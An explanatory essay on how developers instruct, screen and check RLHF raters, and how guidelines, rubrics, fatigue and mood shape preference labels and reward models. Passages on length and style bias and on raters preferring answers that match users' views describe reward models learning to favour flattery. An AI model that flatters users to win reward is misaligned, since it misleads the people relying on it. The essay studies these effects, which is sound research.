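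Partial return is also easier for the algorithm because, as Assmus and colleagues note, regret assumes more knowledge of how actions affect the task. To estimate regret in the delivery task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues approximated the best attainable value using a set of policies prepared in advance. They had recorded how often each policy drives, hits sheep and so on, so the program could quickly recalculate each policy's value whenever the reward estimate changed. This shortcut requires a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features. Even then, the loss fluctuated during training, and the researchers kept the reward function with the lowest loss.

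In some tasks, a developer can avoid the choice by selecting suitable pairs. If there are no chance events and two clips share the same start and end states, the values of those states cancel, so partial return and regret predict the same answer. Marklund and Van Roy found that pairs with a common end state also speed up learning under their own model, the bootstrapped return. If one van takes three moves between two cells and another takes five, comparing them also shows the penalty for a move. But a developer can't use such pairs to learn whether one end state is better than another.

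The target models also differ in what can be learned from their labels. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' lottery example, suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 1,000, so buying one loses 1 on average.

| | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Not buying | 0 | 0 |
| Buying and losing | −2 | 1 |
| Buying and winning | 998 | 1 |

Raters who follow partial return prefer winning to not buying and not buying to losing. As in the earlier gamble, if they never err, their labels show which outcomes are better but not whether to take the risk. Raters who follow regret prefer not buying to buying, whether the ticket wins or loses, and are indifferent between the two tickets because both came from the same bad decision.

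The two kinds of label together say more. Let $w$ be the value of winning and $l$ the size of the loss. Partial-return labels show that both are positive. Regret labels show that buying is a bad bet, so $0.001w$ is less than $0.999l$. Combining them gives

$$0 < w < 999\,l$$

Regret labels for lotteries with other odds would narrow this range, and the learner could then work out which new lotteries are worth entering. Knox and colleagues connect this to a standard point in economics, that choices between outcomes reveal only their order, while choices between gambles can also reveal how much better one outcome is than another.

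Nobody has yet tried Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' proposal to collect several kinds of label. The learner could record which question each rater had answered, apply the matching preference model and look for a single reward function that minimises the combined loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = \text{loss}_{\text{partial}}(\hat r) + \text{loss}_{\text{regret}}(\hat r)$$

Separate groups of raters would probably be best, since someone who learns both rules may confuse them. The plan also depends on raters following their assigned rule. When raters were asked about immediate outcomes, partial return matched only 65.2% of their answers, so a learner that treated every answer as a partial-return label would misinterpret many of them.

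## How language-model developers instruct and screen their raters

In the delivery experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught raters what every outcome was worth, then tried to change how the raters used those values. Companies that train chatbots concentrate on the first step, telling raters what counts as a good answer and how to settle conflicts, such as when a useful answer carries some risk.

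This makes sense when raters compare single responses. If the conversation ends there, partial return and regret predict the same choice, so the statistic no longer matters, but the reward function is still open. A simple one might be:

$$r = w_1 \times \text{helpfulness} + w_2 \times \text{truthfulness} + w_3 \times \text{harmlessness}$$

Developers can use guidelines to define the three qualities and set their weights. It helps if raters agree on the definitions and weights, because a learner that pools many raters' answers treats them as coming from one reward function.

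### Written guidelines

Early guidelines were short. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave raters a few lines of instructions per task and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled themselves. For one task, raters chose the happiest of four ways to continue a text. The researchers also told them how to weigh offensiveness against cheerfulness, by treating sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative however cheerful it was.

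Ziegler and colleagues told raters of summaries to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the trained models mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers suggest that copying was an easy way to be accurate, and that some raters may have checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, listed six criteria for judging summaries, in rough order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They told raters that there were no firm rules for trading these off and that they would learn how through practice and feedback. For separate ratings from 1 to 7, the researchers used a rubric describing what deserved a 1, a 4 and a 7. A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy.

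OpenAI later gave raters written instructions for cases where helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes these instructions, which were used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When raters produced training labels, they were to put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice.

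The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those raters used to judge the finished system. Ouyang and colleagues write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting these first in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

They also stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", which raters couldn't judge well because it meant guessing how someone would use the output. The researchers instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

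Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Bai and colleagues reasoned in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses that contained dead links.

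To collect data on harm, the developers asked raters to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful of two responses. An audit of the data, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), found that most raters took harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal. But some wrote prompts unlikely to produce anything harmful, such as one asking whether time only flows forward.

### Tests for candidates

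OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT with a four-part screening. The researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive requests and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers loosely applied cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written responses.

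Meta describes a longer process in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open-weight chatbots. Candidates took four tests:

1. A 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. Candidates needed 90% on the first part and an average score of 4 on the other two.
2. In a test of 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the written examples.
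3. They graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26.
4. They wrote responses to at least six prompts and needed an average score above 4.

The third test is strict. If we treat the questions as independent, a candidate who agrees with the team 90% of the time has about an 81% chance of passing, and one who agrees 80% of the time has about a 23% chance. In the 2020 summary project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a set of comparisons. A candidate with that rate of agreement would pass Meta's test only about 5% of the time. Meta's questions were therefore probably clearer than everyday comparisons. If so, passing shows that a candidate can apply the guidelines to clear cases but reveals less about how they would judge close ones.

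Anthropic selected raters by checking samples of their writing rather than by measuring agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI would also judge its answers well. They first checked the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had supplied some 80% of the data, so the "wisdom of the crowd" they hoped for initially came from a small group.

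### Gold labels, feedback and removal

After recruitment, developers can check raters against answers fixed in advance. In the 2019 project, the data-labelling company Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted labelers. It used comparisons on which several of them agreed as gold labels, which it mixed into the work of a larger group of freelancers. It then removed freelancers who did badly on these comparisons.

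At first, freelancers couldn't tell the test items from real work, because the same model had written both. As training changed the model, its new text began to look different from the old test items. A rater could then, in principle, recognize the test items and take more care on them. Developers who use hidden tests need to keep replacing the test items with examples from the current model.

Stiennon and colleagues relied more on teaching. They compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. In paid training, new raters learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. They stayed on if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

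During the main work, 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the raters. Raters also had a chat room for difficult comparisons, office hours, and occasional video calls. The researchers fired the lowest performers, although leaving out the labels of raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model.

They also looked for drift, a gradual change in raters' standards. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from a fixed model and human-written ones. Because these two kinds of summary stayed the same, a change in how often raters preferred one kind would probably have meant that their standards had changed. That rate stayed roughly constant.

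Other projects had another person review the work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI often had a second rater comment in detail on the first rater's work, and the first could reply. At Meta, content managers approved written answers, fixed small problems or sent the answers back with feedback.

Chat rooms clear up misunderstandings, and when a researcher settles a hard case there, raters also learn a new rule that may not appear in the written guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues say that because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases, "we are aligning to our preferences", and by extension to OpenAI's.

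Anthropic also had a Slack channel, which Bai and colleagues say they used to make sure the pay was fair and to hear about problems. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) instead describes it as a place to discuss hard cases, which would have mixed the researchers' judgments with the raters'.

### How often raters agree

The published agreement rates are not directly comparable, because some raters chose from four options and others from two. One correction is to ask how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

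$$\frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The corrected figures are in brackets. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Project | Raters with each other | Raters with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy text, four options | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries, four options | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
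| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries, two options | 72% (0.44) | 73% (0.46) | 73% (0.46) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, many tasks | 72.6% (0.45) | not given | not given |
| Bai and colleagues, conversations, two options | not given | about 63% (0.26) | not given |

(Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers and allowed ties, so treating 50% as chance is only approximate.)

In 2019, raters agreed with the researchers much less than the researchers agreed with each other. A year later, in a project where researchers taught raters more and kept in closer contact with them, that gap had disappeared. Both projects involved summaries, so this is decent evidence that the process helped, although the raters, models and articles also differed. Anthropic gave its raters little guidance, and they agreed with its researchers about as little as the 2019 raters had with theirs. This may also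 be because open-ended conversations are harder to judge than summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues found that even the researchers on their team agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, but about 95% of the time on ones they had discussed. Some of that increase must come from settling on an answer together, so they wouldn't necessarily agree as often on new pairs.

Screening raters doesn't guarantee that they will agree with each other. For InstructGPT, the screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The test selected people partly for agreement with the researchers rather than with each other. Coyne suggests that agreement is also low in general because instructions to reward "harmless" answers often leave raters unsure whether to apply their own standard, the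 company's or the public's.

### Moving the trade-off out of the rater's hands

Developers can avoid some disagreements by asking raters about each quality separately, though they then have to combine the answers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules that each made sense on their own for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. One rule forbade financial advice but allowed answers to general questions about investment. After a tutorial and comprehension checks, a rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it and then reported whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best response overall.

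When Sparrow chose among several candidate responses, the software multiplied two numbers. One was a preference score between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for a response of average quality. The other was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the response kept each rule:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose that a response has a probability of only 0.1 of keeping one rule ($p_i = 0.1$) and is certain to keep the other 22. The geometric mean is $0.1^{1/23}$, or about 0.90, so the response loses only about 10% of its score. With a preference score of 0.73, it would still beat an average response that keeps every rule, by 0.66 to 0.50. The penalty for breaking one rule is this small because of the formula, not because a rater chose it.

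Meta collected more than a million comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as likely to produce unsafe responses and for any response with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

### The same pair under two developers' instructions

*Llama 2* includes a good test case in which a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works and how the masterminds set it up. The response explains the fraud step by step and ends by noting that Ponzi schemes are illegal. A rater might have to compare this explanation with a plain refusal.

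| Instructions | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training labels, 2022 | Explanation | Helpfulness comes first |
| OpenAI, final evaluation, 2022 | Probably the explanation | It is much more helpful, but a rater who sees more than a slight risk, or a high-stakes subject, should choose the refusal |
| Meta, helpfulness comparison, 2023 | Explanation | It answers the question |
| Meta, safety comparison, 2023 | Probably the refusal | The explanation could help someone commit a crime |

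Meta's reward models gave the explanation 0.98 for helpfulness but only 0.21 for safety. The report has no score for a refusal of this question, but a refusal of another request, for ways to cheat car buyers, scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. The inverse of the logistic function turns these scores back into rewards. If a refusal here scored the same, the helpfulness model would give a probability of 0.99 that the explanation is preferred, and the safety model would give the same probability that the refusal is preferred.

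What the chatbot learns therefore depends on Meta's tag. Without the tag, the software compares the helpfulness scores, because the explanation's safety score is above 0.15, and the explanation scores higher, at 0.98 to 0.20. With the tag, the software compares the safety scores, and the refusal scores higher, at 0.95 to 0.21. At OpenAI the rater would have made this trade-off, whereas at Meta it depended on how staff had classified the prompt.

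### What developers disclose now

OpenAI began publishing parts of its guidelines soon after it released ChatGPT. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) describes a set for difficult topics. On racism, for instance, the chatbot should describe people's viewpoints without judging one group as good or bad. In 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* stated that the company intended to use it to guide the researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF. The newsletter Interconnects inferred that OpenAI's training team probably already had a similar internal document.

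The Model Spec contains absolute rules, defaults that users or developers can override, and decision rubrics for grey areas, which list considerations without a mechanical way to weigh them. For example, a model acting on a user's behalf should avoid irreversible steps and unpleasant surprises, but also finish the task efficiently.

The instructions also include worked examples, often with one good and one bad response. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response provides the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to think about the ethics. A rater who applied this example would choose the plan, even though the other response might seem more responsible.

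Raters' instructions may differ from the public document. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the public version may not include every detail, though it is consistent with the behaviour the company intends. In 2026, OpenAI added that the public version is not a complete account of its training methods or of every internal policy distinction. Outsiders can therefore read much of the standard OpenAI wants its models to meet, but they can't tell how closely a rater's instructions follow it.

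D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and product documents from 2017 onwards. They concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for outsiders to evaluate the deployed systems properly, and singled out the selection and instruction of raters as stages that strongly affect what a system treats as good.

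Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used an AI system's judgments for harmlessness. Written principles can then instruct the AI system directly, so no human rater has to interpret them.

Some of the most specific recent evidence about raters' instructions comes from leaks. In July 2025, Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* described 83 pages of safety guidance from Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose clients include Google and OpenAI. Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, and the article doesn't establish which chatbots, if any, it helped to train.

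Surge used pairs of similar requests to show which ones a chatbot should refuse. A chatbot should refuse to tell a user how to break into an office building, but could explain in general terms how people do it. By this standard, a rater would probably accept a high-level answer to the Ponzi question. The rule on medical questions was much stricter. Chatbots could never give medical advice and should refer the user to a professional. A rater would have to rank that referral above a sound answer about a minor ailment, whereas OpenAI's 2022 training instructions would favour the sound answer.

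Surge also warned raters against marking too much as unsafe, telling them that if they kept flagging responses they personally thought were fine, they might be misreading the rules.

The other leak concerned Anthropic. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used* quotes a Business Insider report on a Surge spreadsheet for workers fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The spreadsheet listed approved sources, such as Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and banned ones, such as the *New York Times* and Reddit. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the file was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out. Anthropic said that the vendor had made the list without its involvement and that it hadn't known of the list until that day. If so, a developer could publish all its own guidelines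 and still leave out rules that its raters were following.

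## What guidelines and rubrics do to labels and reward models

Detailed guidelines can make raters agree much more often. It is harder to tell whether their answers also improve, because most studies measure only agreement.

### One standard or many views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims for a set of labels. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one standard that the designers have written down. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, as in a survey. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to enforce its content policy, while a researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

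If labels are meant to be prescriptive, a disagreement between raters means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. If they are meant to be descriptive, the raters may hold different beliefs, although one of them could also have made a mistake. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets follow neither aim clearly, so they neither capture the range of views nor apply one standard consistently. Anthropic's early data seem to fit this description, since raters decided for themselves what "helpful" meant and the learner then pooled their answers.

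To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
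| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Like the bracketed figures in the previous section, Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, but it estimates chance agreement from how often raters used each label. A kappa of 0.20 implies that about 80% of the descriptive group's labels fell into one category. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 67% of the time, so the group's 73.9% agreement is not much better than chance.

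The control group knew that a standard existed and had a definition of it, yet its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal views did. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. Raters with little guidance apparently fall back on their own opinions, even when they are asked to apply criteria. The guidelines brought people to one standard, but the experiment measured only agreement, so that standard could still have been a poor definition of hate speech.

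### What raters pick up from examples

Guidelines usually include examples, and people can copy features of those examples that the designers never meant to teach. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, call this instruction bias. They examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most of them made up of questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of what the crowdworkers wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples and 59% of the collected questions began with "What is the name" or a close variant.

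Some patterns may be natural for the task, so the researchers asked graduate students to write questions with and without examples. When the task was to ask about the duration of events, 68% of the questions written with examples used "how long", compared with 38% of those written without. For the other task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions written with examples and 8% of those written without. Only ten people took part, but in both tasks the pattern was more common with examples.

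The patterns also affected the models. A small language model trained only on questions that followed the patterns scored an average of 55.9 on similar test questions and 42.2 on the rest. A larger model had a smaller gap, scoring 54.5 and 50.0.

These people wrote questions instead of choosing between responses, so the percentages don't apply to preference labels. But raters could make a similar mistake. For example, if every good response in the guidelines is a bulleted list, raters may come to favour lists, and the reward model will learn to favour them too. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples. For preference labels, this would probably reduce agreement somewhat, since raters would no longer have learned from the same examples.

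### How much principles leave open

Written principles can't settle every comparison. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term "alignment discretion" for the room that annotators have to decide which response is better. They first sort pairs of responses by what a list of principles implies:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
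- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

They then define four measures of how an annotator (a person, reward model or language model) uses this room.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Arbitrariness | Share of consensus pairs in which the annotator chose the response that the principles opposed |
| Supremacy of principle A over B | Share of pairs with A and B in conflict in which the annotator sided with A |
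| Priority | A weight $w$ for each principle, fitted so that $\text{logistic}(w_A - w_B)$ comes close to the supremacy of A over B |
| Discrepancy | Share of all pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite order |

Suppose "refer to experts" and "be helpful" favour different responses in 100 pairs, and a rater sides with "refer to experts" in 70 of them. The supremacy of "refer to experts" over "be helpful" is then 0.7, and a difference of 0.85 between their weights would reproduce it. With many principles, the weights have to fit all the conflicts at once.

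Buyl and colleagues applied the measures to two public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When there was a consensus, the human labels went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

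"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for this, because the raters had never seen the 21 principles. A rater whose label contradicts them may have followed another reasonable standard, or GPT-4o may have misjudged the pair. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o having supplied the judgments behind the consensus. It would be fairer to test the raters against the instructions they received.

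The measures are more informative about what happens after labelling. Two reward models fine-tuned on Anthropic's data ranked the principles in much the same order as the human labels, with discrepancies of 14.3% and 20.5%. The two chatbots that the researchers trained with these reward models had discrepancies of 71.2% and 43.9%. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. Neither chatbot had moved closer to the raters' priorities during training. The researchers measured the chatbots' priorities by asking them to choose between responses, and the chatbots may weigh principles differently when they write their own. Still, a developer who gets raters to weigh principles as intended shouldn't assume that the chatbot will do the same.

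### Agreement on the wrong criterion

Teams that revise guidelines often judge the revision by agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for systems that handle images and text, improved its instructions over several pilot rounds. The share of unanimous judgments about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. This suggests that the annotators understood the task more uniformly, but it doesn't show whether they were right more often.

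Suppose a developer wants the more accurate of two answers, and the longer answer is more accurate in 60% of pairs. One group of raters judges accuracy unaided, and each rater is right 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. Another group has the rule "prefer the longer answer" and applies it correctly 98% of the time.

| | Raters judge accuracy | Raters follow the length rule |
|---|---|---|
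| Two raters agree | 62.5% | 96% |
| One rater chooses the more accurate answer | 75% | 60% |
| The majority of five raters chooses it | 90% | 60% |

The length rule makes raters agree almost perfectly, but it makes their labels worse. Adding raters helps the first group because their mistakes partly cancel, but it doesn't help the second group, whose mistakes come from the rule they share. A reward model trained on the second group's labels would learn to reward length, however many labels it had. Gold labels wouldn't reveal the problem if the designers had used the same rule to write them.

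Screening out unreliable raters can change the labelling standard as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that dropping highly inconsistent annotators from two preference datasets reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

### Guided labels and better reward models

A study of whether guidelines improve labels has to compare guided with unguided raters and check the result against something other than agreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing this. The same annotators labelled three sets of response pairs with increasing amounts of help. The researchers added each set to existing training data and tested the resulting reward model on standard benchmarks.

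| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels (baseline) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging that pair | 72.1 |
| Also a full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

A language model had written the descriptions and the guidelines for each pair. Together they added 0.7 points over unguided labels. Most of this gain could come from the choice of pairs, because reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is too much for the choice of pairs to explain. It required annotators to check facts with a search engine and to have an AI model run code to see whether it worked. Being able to check a response may therefore have helped more than being told how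 to judge it, although the protocol also contained more detailed rules.

The AI assistants might have passed their own preferences on to the annotators. But in a separate comparison, labels from language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, so the human work probably contributed something. Neither comparison tested how a chatbot would behave after training with each reward model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did test behaviour in the delivery experiments, and found that teaching raters a rule could help or harm, depending on the rule.

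Rubric quality seems to matter a great deal. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses. For each request, experts wrote a rubric, a short list of yes-or-no checks, without seeing the responses. Two experienced annotators then judged 100 of the pairs, once with the experts' rubrics and once with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Their choices matched the benchmark's preference labels 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. When Gemini was the judge, agreement with the labels fell similarly, from 83% to 54%.

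One request called for a graphic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The experts' rubric rewarded a clear, brief refusal, but Gemini's rewarded including the requested details, which reversed the preference. So even capable raters can produce a bad label by following their instructions. But no annotators worked without a rubric, so we can't tell from the study how much the experts' rubrics helped, or whether Gemini's were worse than having none.

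AI judges are cheaper to test, but the results conflict on whether detailed guidance helps. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), judges of every size chose the preferred answer to health questions more often when they had a rubric for the question, and the smaller judges gained most. Models trained on rubric-based rewards also outperformed the models they started from. *AIR* (2025) reports that models were better aligned when an AI judge scored one response at a time without complex guidelines.

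The effect of a rubric can depend on which model uses it. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added examples and context to essay-grading rubrics and presented each criterion separately. When the models graded one set of essays for organisation, GPT-4o's correlation with human graders rose from 0.50 to 0.54, while the correlation for Meta's Llama fell from 0.55 to 0.53. The human grades came from existing datasets, so the edits affected only the AI judges, and the study measured only agreement. None of these results can replace a test with human raters.

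### Length, style and confidence

A guideline can tell raters to ignore length, but a rater may not know that one answer felt more thorough because it was longer. Length is also sometimes a fair reason to prefer an answer, since a longer answer may cover more of what the user needs. Because of this overlap, a reward model can easily fail to separate length from coverage.

Zhang and colleagues selected many of their benchmark's pairs to have misleading surface features, with the worse response at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Ordinary reward models chose the better response in only about 44% to 50% of the benchmark's pairs, no better than guessing. This weakness may come partly from raters' tastes, but some reward models also learn from AI-generated labels.

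Better data can reduce a reward model's bias toward elaborate style. Liu and colleagues compared their new reward model with an older one built on a language model of the same size and family. The older model chose correctly 74.2% of the time when the two responses had the same style, but only 49.3% when the worse response had the more elaborate style. The new model's accuracy fell less, from 95.0% to 86.5%, though some of the bias remained. Human annotators under the strict protocol labelled only a small part of its 26 million training pairs, so the guidelines can't explain all of the improvement.

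Raters can also favour an answer because it flatters the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites earlier research on human preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. A rule such as "be helpful" does little to prevent this, because agreeing with someone can look helpful.

### Fatigue and mood

Raters can know the guidelines well and still apply them less carefully as the work goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three native speakers of Setswana who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. The annotators had trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, but their chance-corrected agreement still fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last.

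Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which could mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet. They also worked faster, but speed doesn't seem to explain the decline. They sped up most early on, while agreement was still high, and tweets with full agreement took about as long as the others.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three people had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the growing gaps partly to the annotators' university deadlines. Working at the same time may have kept their standards aligned, but people who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together and talking. The long gaps were also concentrated in the later batches, so their effect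 is hard to separate from that of fatigue. These were sentiment labels, and preference comparisons might tire people faster or more slowly.

Careless mistakes mostly add noise. A mood that many raters share could be worse, because it might push their answers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They provide a method for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from raters. The evidence they cite for strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material.

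Their mathematics does explain why such a bias would survive averaging. If a fraction $f$ of answers comes from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a response by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability without the bias. If 20% of answers are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, a response that would have won 50% of the time wins 53% of the time. Collecting more answers under the same conditions gives a more precise estimate of the 53% but doesn't remove the bias.

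A reward model that fits these answers scores the favoured response about 0.12 higher than the other, and training can magnify this difference. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving away from its starting point. With a weak penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response instead of the other by $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured $f$ or $\delta$ for preference raters.

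Other evidence on mood is no stronger. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but the experiments simulate both.

A developer could test whether distressing material affects raters' later choices by giving them the same kinds of pairs at random points in a shift, some after routine work and some after distressing material. Because the order would be random, a consistent difference in their choices would have to come from the preceding work. OpenAI's check for drift in its 2020 summary project, which tracked how often raters preferred summaries from a fixed source, could detect slower changes. Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal a shared mood, since raters under the same strain may still agree with each other.

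## Whether shaped answers still carry evidence about the rater's values

Raters can agree with each other, and with a preference model, without revealing anything about what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend their interventions on the grounds that they change only how people turn a reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. For this defence to work, two conditions have to hold:

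- **Stability:** the rater values the same things, to the same degree, with or without the intervention.
- **Dependence:** a rater with different values would still have given different answers.

A lesson that persuades raters to care more about safety violates stability because it changes their values. If raters instead obey an instruction to always choose the safer path, their answers no longer depend on their values, which violates dependence even if they still care only about speed.

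### What one answer is worth

Suppose half of all raters value only speed and the other half only safety. A rater compares a fast path with a safe one and answers "safe". The learner assumes that people choose the path that matches their values 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{values safety} \mid \text{"safe"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

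If raters really manage only 70%, the same calculation gives 0.7, so the learner's estimate of 0.9 is too high. Training that raises 70% to 90% makes that estimate correct. But if raters are told to pick the safe path and everyone obeys, both kinds of rater answer "safe". The probability should then stay at 0.5 because the answer is uninformative, yet the learner's estimate is still 0.9.

| Raters | Belief in safety that one "safe" answer justifies | Belief that three such answers justify | Information in one answer |
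|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 70% reliable | 70% | 93% | 0.12 bits |
| Trained, 90% reliable | 90% | 99.9% | 0.53 bits |
| Told to pick the safe path | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The learner reaches 90% and then 99.9% in every row. (The calculation for three answers assumes that they come from the same rater and that any mistakes are independent. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.)

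In this example, training makes each answer more than four times as informative about the rater's values. Shaping can therefore add evidence as well as destroy it, so unshaped answers are not necessarily the best evidence.

In practice, instructions often make raters' answers independent of their values on one question but not on another. When OpenAI told its raters in 2022 to put helpfulness first, their labels stopped being evidence of how they would weigh helpfulness against harm, but could still show which answer they found more helpful. A developer who keeps track of this difference can still learn from such labels, but shouldn't present them as evidence of how the raters would make the trade-off.

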